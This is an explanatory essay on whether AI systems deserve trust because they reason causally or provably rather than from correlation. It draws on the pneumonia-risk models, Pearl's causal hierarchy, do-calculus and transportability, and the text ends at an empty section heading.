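# Can an AI system be trusted because it reasons provably about cause and effect, and not from statistical correlation?

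## What is being compared?

Developers build most of today's AI systems by statistical learning, which means fitting a model to data so that it predicts well on further data of the same kind. This method doesn't require an explanation of why the patterns in the data hold. Other researchers build models of cause and effect, drawing heavily on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Others, in an older tradition, build systems that reason in explicit symbols, so that a person can check each step. Some people conclude that AI deserves trust only if it reasons in one of these two ways and somebody can prove that it does so correctly. Others think a good enough test record is sufficient, whatever is inside the system. People in this dispute tend to conflate what a system contains with what grounds anyone has for relying on it. A hospital project from the 1990s shows why these are separate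 questions.

### The pneumonia model

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. For seven of the eight models, at most about two patients died among the tenth of test patients, about 435 people, that the model rated as lowest risk.

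One of the methods produced if-then rules, and on one of the project's datasets it generated the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described this result in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and found the same pattern when they fitted a newer kind of model to the old records. Their explanation is that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. They give no treatment figures to support this, but it is medically plausible and later authors accept it.

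The asthma pattern was a correct forecast of who would die under the care hospitals then gave. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this quantity the risk "under current care". The project needed a different quantity, the risk if the patient goes home. The pattern was dangerous for that purpose because a low score would have been a reason to withhold the treatment that had made the score low.

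A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. The asthma figure in the records is an average over the kinds of care *c* that asthmatics received:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=\sum_{c}P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},c)\,P(c\mid\text{asthma})$$

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 95% of asthmatics went to intensive care, where 6% died, and 5% went to an ordinary ward, where 20% died. Their average death rate is 6.7%, well below the 11% for everyone. Now suppose 30% would die at home. That 30% can't be worked out from the 6.7%, or from more records of the same kind, because every patient in the database was an inpatient.

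Cooper and colleagues knew this and stated the assumption they needed, that a hospital patient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low one at home. They explained that they could not test this by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, because some severely ill people would be sent home. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the assumption was false for asthmatics.

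The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, by a wide margin on one dataset, but they were never used on patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the two correctly 86% of the time on that dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. However, nobody could tell what patterns the network had learned. The team inferred that it must have learned the asthma pattern too, though they do not report checking, and they worried more about what else it had learned. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because a person could correct it by changing one weight.

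### The terms

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used. Here, using the system would have caused the shift, because doctors who acted on the scores would have changed the care that the scores depended on.

An intervention is an outside change that sets a variable or alters the process that determines its value. The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x. In this notation, the project needed P(death | asthma, do(care = home)), but it had P(death | asthma).

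A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and the mechanism that produces each variable. It can be used to compute the results of interventions. For the pneumonia case, a minimal graph has three arrows: from asthma to death, from asthma to care, and from care to death. Drawing this graph would have shown that the recorded death rate for asthmatics reflects two effects of asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous but also gets the patient better treatment. The graph would not have supplied the death rate for asthmatics at home, because no record contained it.

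Symbolic reasoning derives conclusions by applying explicit rules to discrete symbols. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule learner and gives an example of its output: if the patient is younger than 23 and the blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk.

A specification is an exact statement of what counts as correct or safe behaviour. The project's clinicians came close to writing one. They wanted about 99% of the patients whom the model labelled low risk to survive. One rule set learned by Ambrosino and colleagues met this target on the test records. It labelled 1,521 patients low risk, 35% of the total, and 15 of them died. But these deaths occurred in hospital, among people receiving hospital care, so a rule set could fully meet the specification and still lead to the wrong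 patients being sent home. Ambrosino and colleagues more or less acknowledge this in their list of the study's limitations.

A guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a system meets its specification, either always or with a stated probability. A test result, such as fifteen deaths in 1,521, is not a guarantee.

"Causal" and "symbolic" describe different properties, though they are often mentioned together as if they were one. The asthma rule was symbolic, but it encoded a correlation, because the program chose its rules by counting how often they predicted correctly on the training records. A neural network can also contain causal content. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to attempt this. One is to constrain a model during training to respect a given causal graph.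 Another is to train a network that compresses its data into a few hidden factors, in the hope that each factor corresponds to a separate cause.

The symbolic form did make the rule readable, so a doctor who knew that asthma is dangerous could see it and remove it. But the causal knowledge behind that correction came from the doctor, and this kind of inspection can miss things. When Caruana and colleagues fitted their newer model, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same explanation. The original project had not recognised either pattern.

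### What a system represents, and the warrant for relying on it

An AI system may represent correlations, causes, symbols or some mixture of these. Whichever it represents, the reason to rely on it may be a proof, a test or a track record.

Van Geloven and colleagues point out that purely predictive methods are enough to forecast what a treatment would do when the data come from a randomised trial. A plain statistical fit can then be used to answer a causal question without changing the model's internal structure, and the answer is justified by how the experimenters collected the data.

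An excellent record of accurate predictions doesn't show that acting on them will help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case. A cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy takes the treatment away from the people it would have helped. As a result, they die sooner, the model separates short-term from long-term survivors even better than before, and anyone monitoring its accuracy would call the deployment a success.

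Crossing the two questions, with representation reduced to causal or statistical and warrant to proved or unproved, gives four cells, all of them occupied.

| | Proved | Unproved |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | The PC algorithm, which infers causal graphs from data | A causal network of why mothers in Uttar Pradesh give birth at home or in a clinic |
| **Statistical** | A model trained with differential privacy | The pneumonia neural network |

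Cooper and colleagues tried the PC algorithm, among other methods. It works out which variables are statistically independent of which others, given the rest, and keeps the causal graphs that fit. With enough data, it provably finds the right family of graphs, provided that there are no hidden variables and that the independences in the data reflect the graph and not a coincidence. On the pneumonia records, some of its output pointed to hidden variables. The theorem was sound, but its guarantee holds only when its assumptions do, and one of them looked false here. The researchers instead used the algorithm to select nine predictors for an ordinary logistic regression.

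The Uttar Pradesh network comes from the Surgo Foundation, whose staff described it in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They surveyed families and fitted a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows carry probabilities, to find what directly affects whether a mother gives birth in a health facility. They were surprised to find that access to transport mattered but distance to the facility did not. Having a delivery plan also mattered. This causal claim had no proof behind it, but the foundation was preparing to test it in a pilot where health workers help mothers make a plan.

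A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any result by no more than a set factor. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as stability under changes to the training data. Differential privacy is a real guarantee for a statistical system, and there are others, but it covers only privacy. A pneumonia model could be provably differentially private and still rate asthmatics as safe to send home, because the asthma pattern holds across the patient population and does not depend on any one record.

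The pneumonia network's test result was good for one purpose and worthless for another, so the question "is the model trustworthy?" is incomplete unless it names a purpose. The useful sense of trust in this debate is justified reliance on a system for a stated purpose and over a stated range of conditions. (Philosophers have richer accounts, some of which require knowledge of the mechanism.) Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired version of his own pneumonia model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get, so if that care changes, the insurer's reliance on the model is no longer justified.

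### Three positions

The strong claim is that an AI system can be trusted only if it reasons provably about cause and effect. It is hard to find anyone who defends the whole claim, because different people tend to defend its two halves. In a 2023 paper on provably safe systems, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro come close to defending the half about proof. They argue that the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements written by humans. They rely on formal verification, which a system could pass without reasoning causally. Binkyte and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, come closest to defending the half about causes. They argue that causal reasoning becomes necessary once a system must be fair, private, robust and explainable together, because observational data cannot in general reveal which dependencies are spurious. But they do not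 ask for proof, and they grant that statistical methods may suffice for a single goal and a limited set of changes. That concession arguably puts them in the next camp.

Most advocates of causal methods seem to make the weaker claim that causal reasoning deserves more trust than correlation, at least where people act on the output. Ilya Shpitser of Johns Hopkins University, in Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, warns of "a very low level of assurance" when people use predictive systems without causal inference in fields such as healthcare and law. Pearl, in the same article, describes using causal assumptions to determine what to estimate and machine learning to estimate it. The Surgo staff also see an important role for prediction, for instance in forecasting crop yields. Van Geloven and colleagues say that a model that supports a treatment decision must predict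 outcomes under each treatment on offer, but one that helps with care planning need not.

One view is that trust doesn't require causal reasoning at all. The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. He observed that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, and argued that where causal knowledge is patchy, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

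The asthma rule does not refute him, because the project had verified accuracy only for hospital care. Cooper and colleagues proposed the right test, which is to give the model to some clinicians at random, withhold it from others, and see whether more patients go home without an increase in deaths or serious illness. A good result would justify using the model regardless of what it represented. An advocate of causal models can reply that such a trial would detect the asthma error only through what happened to asthmatics who went home, and that if there were few of them, the overall death rate might not show it.

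## Why can correlations fail when conditions change?

The pneumonia project had records of deaths under hospital care but needed information about deaths at home. Pearl explains this kind of mismatch by sorting questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the level above. Economists made a version of this argument in the 1940s. More recently, some writers have concluded from the theorem that today's AI models can't reason about causes, but that conclusion also depends on a weak premise about what the models learn from.

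### Three levels of question

The lowest level, association, is about how likely Y is given that we observe X = x, written P(Y | X = x). The middle level, intervention, is about how likely Y is if somebody sets X to x, written P(Y | do(X = x)). The highest level, the counterfactual, is about what Y would have been if X had been different, given what X and Y actually were.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three levels with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug for high blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

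In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. This association arises because most of the people who got the drug were resistant. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, so P(survive | do(drug)) is 25%. If nobody got the drug, 40% would survive (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3). So the drug is harmful on average, even though it looks helpful in the records.

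One counterfactual question is whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. In this model, only about 2% of such patients would have lived, because nearly all of them lacked resistance. No experiment can measure that figure directly, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

All these figures come from the same causal model. To compute the result of an intervention, one replaces the mechanism that normally sets X (here, the doctors' prescribing) with a constant, leaves the other mechanisms alone and recalculates. For a counterfactual, one first works out which hidden circumstances fit what happened, such as whether the patient was resistant, and then makes the same replacement and recalculates. This is easy for someone who has the whole model, but people usually have only data.

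### Two models that fit the same data

Consider two models of how the yes-or-no variables X and Y arise. In the direct model, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In the hidden-coin model, U is a fair coin toss that nobody records. X always copies U, Y copies U with probability 0.8, and X has no effect on Y.

| | Direct model | Hidden-coin model |
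|---|---|---|
| X and Y both 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X and Y both 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X is 1, Y is 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $P(Y=1\mid X=1)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A statistical learner that fits these data will predict that Y equals X, and it will be right 80% of the time under either model, including on new test data of the same kind. Suppose somebody then starts setting X to 1 every time. The learner is still right 80% of the time under the direct model, but its accuracy falls to 50% under the hidden-coin model, because setting X does not affect U. Collecting more of the old data would not have shown which model was correct, since both generate exactly the same data.

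The data limit P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) only slightly. In half the records X was already 1, so setting it to 1 would have changed nothing, and those records contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y is 1. In the other half X was 0, and the records don't show what Y would have been if X had been set to 1, so that half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and for every value in that range there is a causal model that fits the data.

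We could answer this question with an experiment in which we set X by tossing a separate coin and then observe Y. Without an experiment, we could assume that X comes before Y and that nothing hidden affects both, in which case the answer must be 0.8.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The theorem extends this example to all causal models that could govern a given list of observed variables. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the level of intervention collapses into the level of association if every model that matches the true one on observed data also matches it on the results of all interventions. Passive observation would then be enough to answer any question about interventions. Similarly, the counterfactual level collapses if agreement on all interventions guarantees agreement on all counterfactuals. They proved that the set of models in which either kind of collapse happens has measure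 zero.

Measure zero means that these models take up no volume in the space of possible models, much as a line takes up no area in a square. A causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception. Exceptions still exist, though. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always equals X, experiments settle every counterfactual. Exact copying like this has probability 0 in a smooth random draw but is ordinary in a digital circuit, so "almost always" is not a frequency among the systems that people build or study. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, however, because observed data alone never determine the results of every intervention.

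The proof constructs a rival model. Suppose that one observed variable affects another in the true model. In the rival, a single hidden variable sets all the observed variables at once, in proportions that match the data exactly, and no observed variable affects any other. The hidden-coin model is such a rival to the direct model.

If no observed variable affects another in the true model, the rival model must include an effect that never shows up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two hidden fair coins. In the true model, one coin determines whether a patient gets a treatment and the other determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival model, patients get the treatment only when the coins match, and they recover when coin 1 lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients with tails on coin 1 and heads on coin 2, but they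 never get it because their coins don't match. In both models, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the data. But giving everyone the treatment would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the true model and raise it to 75% in the rival.

The rival model has to change which patients recover with or without a treatment, but not how many recover in each case. It then predicts the same results for interventions but different counterfactuals. For example, if half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover in a randomised trial, the treatment may have no effect on anyone, or half the patients may recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have lived without the treatment in the second. The general proof makes a much smaller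 change of this kind. It takes two settings of the hidden variables that lead to different outcomes and swaps those outcomes with a small probability.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that none of this makes causal inference impossible in general, because assumptions can supply what the data lack. For example, Ibeling and Icard (2021) mention in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observed data are enough to recover the entire causal model if there are no hidden common causes, every effect is linear, and the random noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

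It is hard to know whether such assumptions are true. Ibeling and Icard proved a second version of the theorem, which implies that no assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experiments in general can be statistically verified, even with infinitely many ideal experiments. A proof about what an intervention will do also has to start from assumptions, and passive data can't fully support them. Experiments or background knowledge must do so, like the doctors' knowledge that asthma is dangerous. Advocates of causal models face the same problem as everyone else, but they usually write their assumptions down, so other people can challenge them.

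### The older argument in economics

Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of representing an intervention as a change to one equation in a system to the econometrics of the 1940s. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) called a relation "autonomous" to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could measure precisely how speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal, and use the result to drive at a chosen speed. But the relation would no longer hold once some part of the car changed. Relations that describe how the engine works are more autonomous, because they would hold under more changes.

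In 1976, Robert Lucas made a famous criticism of economic policy models. Their equations summarise how people make decisions. But people decide differently when policy changes, so a new policy will alter the equations that economists are using to predict its effects.

The standard illustration is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Economists had read it as a menu, from which a government could choose lower unemployment and pay for it with higher inflation. A simple model shows what might go wrong:

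$$u = u^{*} - a\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

Here *u* is unemployment, *u\** is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The number *a* measures how strongly unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Suppose normal unemployment is 6%, *a* is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year when inflation happens to reach 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. In records covering many such years, unemployment is clearly lower when inflation is higher. But if the government now aims for 4% inflation permanently, people come to expect 4%, the bracket becomes zero and unemployment returns to 6%.

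This failure differs from the hidden coin. In the sketch, inflation does affect unemployment, at least when it comes as a surprise. The new policy changes people's expectations, which the Phillips curve left out. A causal model with an arrow from inflation to unemployment would fail in the same way if it held expectations fixed. So a model needs to include whatever the new policy will change, as well as having the correct causal arrows.

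The historical evidence is mixed. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring inflation down. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little sign that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in the equations for wages when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two largest came with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. Lucas seems to have been right that these relations can shift, but his argument doesn't let us predict which ones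 will shift after a given policy change, or how soon.

Critics also reply that structural models, which economists build from people's aims and constraints, have not always forecast better than simpler statistical ones. This is a fair objection to the view that structure guarantees accuracy, since a structural model can have the wrong structure. But it isn't much of an answer to Lucas, because his argument was about what happens when policy changes, and a good correlation may be all a forecaster needs when policy stays roughly the same.

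### Does the theorem confine AI models to association?

Pearl (2018) described seven tasks that he considered out of reach for learning systems that work only with associations. The statistician Fokoué (2026) makes a stronger claim in a preprint, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, that virtually all current language models, vision transformers (which recognize images) and diffusion models (which generate images) are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", meaning association.

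Fokoué starts from the mathematical result that observational data can't in general answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals without extra assumptions about structure. He then says that these AI systems learn only from observational data. If they also bring no suitable assumptions, they can't work out the effects of interventions. As support, he points out that developers train language models to predict text from the text before it, which amounts to fitting P(Y | X). He concludes that when such a model appears to reason about causes, it must be drawing on regularities in its training data.

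The mathematical result is sound, but a system that fits P(Y | X) can still estimate causal effects if X was randomised in its data. Van Geloven and colleagues' point about randomised trials applies here too. If a separate coin toss had set X in the two-coin example, an ordinary statistical fit would correctly give 0.8 under the direct model and 0.5 under the hidden-coin model. Bareinboim (2025) lists randomised experiments among the data that a causal analysis can use.

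The claim that these systems learn only from observation is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that tries actions and records the results collects data about interventions. That is why Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, at the second level in their 2020 chapter. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) also say that such agents typically deal with the effects of actions, and that data on past interventions may be enough to answer questions about those effects.

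Fokoué himself discusses a form of reinforcement learning for language models, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. The model's own answers cause the scores, so this is a form of intervention, but a limited one. The model learns how its answers affect the score, which may differ from how well they serve people, and Fokoué rightly criticizes that gap. Its experience also covers only the actions it has tried, in the conditions in which it tried them.

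A further problem for the argument, which Fokoué doesn't address, is that much of a language model's training text reports experiments, even though the text is observational in the sense that nobody ran an experiment on the sentences. Someone who reads that "patients who were randomly assigned the drug died more often" can learn the result of an intervention without running the trial. A defender of Fokoué could reply that repeating a published result is very different from working out the effect of an untried intervention. That may be true of some models, but how much they learn from such text is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

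One of Fokoué's simulations shows that correlations can fail badly when conditions change, but it gives little evidence about what language models can represent. In the simulation, an ordinary predictor relies on an input whose relation to the outcome reverses in the new environment. Its error there is about 18 times its error in training, however much training data it has. For a causally adjusted predictor, the ratio is only 1.06. But Fokoué gave only the adjusted predictor the hidden variable that made the unreliable input look useful. With that variable and enough data, an ordinary statistical fit would also have learned to ignore the unreliable input.

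The argument also moves from what data can justify to what a system can contain, but the theorem limits only what the data can justify. A learner that sees only the two-coin data might happen to adopt the direct model, and if that model happened to be true, the learner would answer questions about interventions correctly. The data alone could not establish that the model was true, which limits the grounds for relying on the learner.

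The same limit applies to people who judge an AI system by its track record. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine an AI doctor whose patients survive the year 90% of the time, compared with 80% for patients of human doctors. The patients chose their own doctors, and three-quarters chose the AI. In the invented model behind these figures, sending everyone to the AI would give 89% survival, and sending everyone to human doctors would give 94%. A randomised trial would reveal these two rates, and a health service might then reasonably drop the AI. But a trial that recorded only the assigned doctor and the outcome would not reveal the best policy, which is to give each patient the kind of doctor they didn't choose. Survival would then be about 98% instead of 90% among patients who prefer the AI, and 85% instead of 80% among the minority who prefer human doctors.

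## What can a causal model prove about new conditions?

Observed data and a causal graph together can determine what a particular intervention would do, though data alone never determine the effects of every intervention. Pearl and others have worked out which questions can be answered from a graph, how to compute the answers, and when a result from one place holds in another. Their proofs are sound, but most assume a graph that somebody has to supply.

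### From a graph to an effect

Identification means showing that the available data and stated assumptions determine a causal quantity. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in every pair of causal models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data. In the two-coin example, we could identify the effect of X on Y from the observed data only after adding assumptions about order and hidden causes.

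The most widely used way to identify an effect is the back-door adjustment. Recall the invented drug that looked helpful because doctors mostly gave it to patients who were naturally resistant to the disease. The graph contains a path from the drug back to resistance and then forward to survival. Pearl calls this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the drug. It links the drug to survival in the records even if the drug does nothing. If the records include resistance, we can close the path by comparing patients with the same resistance and then averaging over the whole population:

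$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Here *z* is resistance. The formula recovers the true survival rates (25% with the drug and 40% without it) from the misleading records, without an experiment. Recording blood pressure would have worked too, because the doctors in this example respond to resistance only through blood pressure.

The adjustment is valid if the variables in *z* block every back-door path and the treatment affects none of them. Every group must also contain both treated and untreated people. No group in the pneumonia records met this last condition, because nobody in the records had stayed at home.

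Adjusting for more variables can make the answer worse. Two coin tosses are independent, but if we know that at least one came up tails and then learn that one is heads, we can infer that the other is tails. In the same way, two unrelated causes become related among people who share an effect of both, so adjusting for that effect opens a closed path between the causes in the graph. The right variables to adjust for therefore depend on the graph, and how well a variable predicts the outcome is a poor guide.

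The back-door formula is one result of a more general method, Pearl's do-calculus. This has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain *do*. Under certain conditions, which anyone can check by tracing paths in the graph, one may:

- drop an observation, if it carries no further information about the outcome;
- replace do(*x*) with an observed *x*, if no back-door path is open;
- drop an action, if it has no effect on the outcome.

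The aim is to reach an expression with no *do* left in it, because ordinary data can then supply the answer. For the drug, the derivation takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}P(y\mid do(x))&=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P(z\mid do(x))\\&=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid do(x))\\&=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second replaces do(*x*) with an observed *x*, because among equally resistant patients only the drug's effect links the prescription to survival. The third drops do(*x*) from the last term, because giving people the drug doesn't change who is resistant.

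The rules also work in some cases where no adjustment is possible, such as when a hidden factor affects both smoking and cancer. Pearl showed that the effect of smoking on cancer is still identifiable if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, the records include tar, and the hidden factor doesn't affect tar directly. An analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combine them.

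Huang and Valtorta (2012) proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that these rules can derive any causal effect that the graph and the observed data determine. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) proved in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* that the same is true for effects within a subgroup. If the rules can't derive an effect, two models exist that fit both the graph and the data but give different values for it. More data of the same kind or a better statistical method won't help. Finding the effect requires a further assumption, such as linear effects, or a different kind of data.

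*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that this completeness has a limit. The paper confirms completeness for the standard problem, where one dataset records all the observed variables together, and for certain combinations of experiments, but it gives a counterexample for arbitrary collections of datasets. In the counterexample, X affects W, Z affects T, and a hidden variable affects both X and Z. Three surveys record X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and the question is how W and T are related.

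In one simple family of such models, the correlation between W and T equals the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. If those three correlations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the W–T correlation is 0.05. If X and Z are uncorrelated, the formula divides by zero, but the surveys still determine that the W–T correlation is zero. A derivation in the do-calculus always ends in a single formula built from sums, products and quotients, and Kivva and colleagues proved that no such formula covers every case. So when the data come from several partial datasets, a failed derivation doesn't prove that the question has no answer.

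### Carrying a trial's result to a city

A causal conclusion is transportable if we can compute it for a new setting from experiments in the old setting and passive observations in the new one. To test for this, Pearl and Bareinboim add markers to the causal graph and call the result a selection diagram. A marker pointing at a variable means the mechanism producing that variable may differ between the settings. If we leave a variable unmarked, we assume its mechanism is the same in both.

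Suppose (with invented numbers) that a randomised trial finds that a treatment cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones. The trial population is 75% young, so the overall cure rate is 70%. A city wants to use the treatment, but only 25% of its patients are young. The researchers put a marker on age and none on recovery. The formula for the city, with a star for quantities that belong to the city, is then:

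$$P^{*}(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^{*}(z)$$

This gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%, or 50%. The cure rates come from the trial and the ages come from the city, so nobody has to run a new trial. The diagram justifies combining them. In it, the difference between the settings affects recovery only through age, so the cure rate at a given age is the same in both. The treatment also doesn't change anyone's age, so the city's ordinary age distribution provides the right weights.

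Demographers have reweighted figures like this for more than a century. The diagram shows when the calculation is correct. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate why that matters with a case where researchers record language skills instead of age. For example, suppose that in the same trial 80% of the young and 40% of the old pass a reading test. The treatment then cures about 74% of those who pass and 60% of those who fail. In a second city, only 30% of patients pass, so reweighting by test result predicts a cure rate of about 64%. But if the second city has the same ages as the trial and differs only in having worse schools, the cure rate there is still 70%, because reading ability has no effect on recovery.

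The researchers can't tell from the trial data which calculation is right. If the test result is only a sign of age, they will get a table of treatment, recovery and test results that they could also have gotten if reading ability itself affected recovery. They have to know from some other source which of the two is true.

The formula is different again if the treatment changes the variable, as it would if cholesterol lay on the path from a drug to heart disease. The weights should then be the cholesterol levels of people in the new setting who take the drug, provided that nothing hidden affects both drug use and cholesterol. If the city differs only in which people its doctors prescribe to, the trial's result carries over unchanged, because randomisation had already removed the influence of doctors' choices. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability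 of Experimental Results*, gave a procedure for deciding from any selection diagram whether the result carries over.

### A difference that nobody marked

Suppose that most old people in the first city take another medicine that interferes with the treatment, so the treatment cures only 10% of the city's old people. The true cure rate in the city is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%. The researchers don't know about the other medicine and leave recovery unmarked. They still get 50%, with no sign of the error, because the formula uses only the trial's cure rates and the city's ages, and neither has changed. If they had marked recovery, the procedure would not have let them carry the result over, unless the city's own records were good enough to identify the effect without the trial.

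The researchers can sometimes detect the mistake from the city's records. Suppose that 80% of the city's old patients take the treatment and that only 10% of these recover. Then 72% of all old patients take it and fail to recover. So if every old patient took it, at most 28% would recover, which contradicts the 40% that the researchers carried over from the trial. But if only 10% of old patients take the treatment, and 10% of these recover, the limit rises to 91% and the records don't reveal the mistake.

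Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that deciding where to put the markers takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single setting. They also call assumptions "self-destructive in their honesty", because the more explicit an assumption is, the more criticism it attracts. This openness to criticism is arguably the diagram's main practical benefit. For example, a doctor from the city who sees that recovery has no marker can ask about other medicines. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of clinical prediction models rarely use such methods.

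### Bounds when there is no exact answer

Researchers who suspect a difference but can't describe it can still set limits on the answer. Suppose the researchers in the example trust the trial's result for young patients but not for old ones. The city's cure rate must then be between 20%, if no old patients recover, and 95%, if all of them do. According to the records, 80% of old patients take the treatment and 10% of those recover, so the cure rate for old patients would be between 8% and 28% if all of them took it. That puts the rate for the whole city between 26% and 41%, a range that includes the true figure of 27.5% but not the formula's 50%.

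Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, turned this idea into a general method. Given data from several settings and a selection diagram, the method computes the worst value that a quantity, such as a classifier's error rate, could take in a new setting. A yes-or-no variable can respond to a yes-or-no cause in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. Any causal model of the two variables therefore amounts to a mixture of these responses. The method searches all the mixtures that reproduce the data and respect the diagram, and finds the one that gives the worst value.

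Jalaldoust and colleagues proved that this bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound would be safe given the same data and diagram. For larger problems, they use neural networks to represent the mechanisms. Their proof of the bound then holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the search is solved exactly, which the usual training methods don't guarantee.

One of their examples shows that a predictor need not use only causal features, the inputs that affect the quantity to be predicted, though this is a common simplification. An outcome depends on ten causes and a hidden disturbance. An input W tracks the disturbance closely in the two training settings but is useless in the new one. Another input, Z, is anti-causal, meaning that the outcome affects it. Z usually copies the outcome, by a mechanism that is the same in every setting. The table gives the error rates of three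 classifiers.

| Inputs used | Training setting 1 | Training setting 2 | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that relied on W did best in training but failed in the new setting. The one that used only causes was stable but mediocre. The anti-causal one was nearly as good as the best in training and stayed that way in the new setting. When Jalaldoust and colleagues searched for the classifier with the smallest worst-case error, they found the one that uses Z alone, whose worst-case error is about 5%. A classifier's reliability in new conditions depends on which mechanisms change, and a diagram can mark the mechanism behind a cause or an effect as liable to change. If the mechanism behind Z changed and nobody had marked it, the 5% would be as misleading as the 50% for the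 city.

### Where the graph comes from

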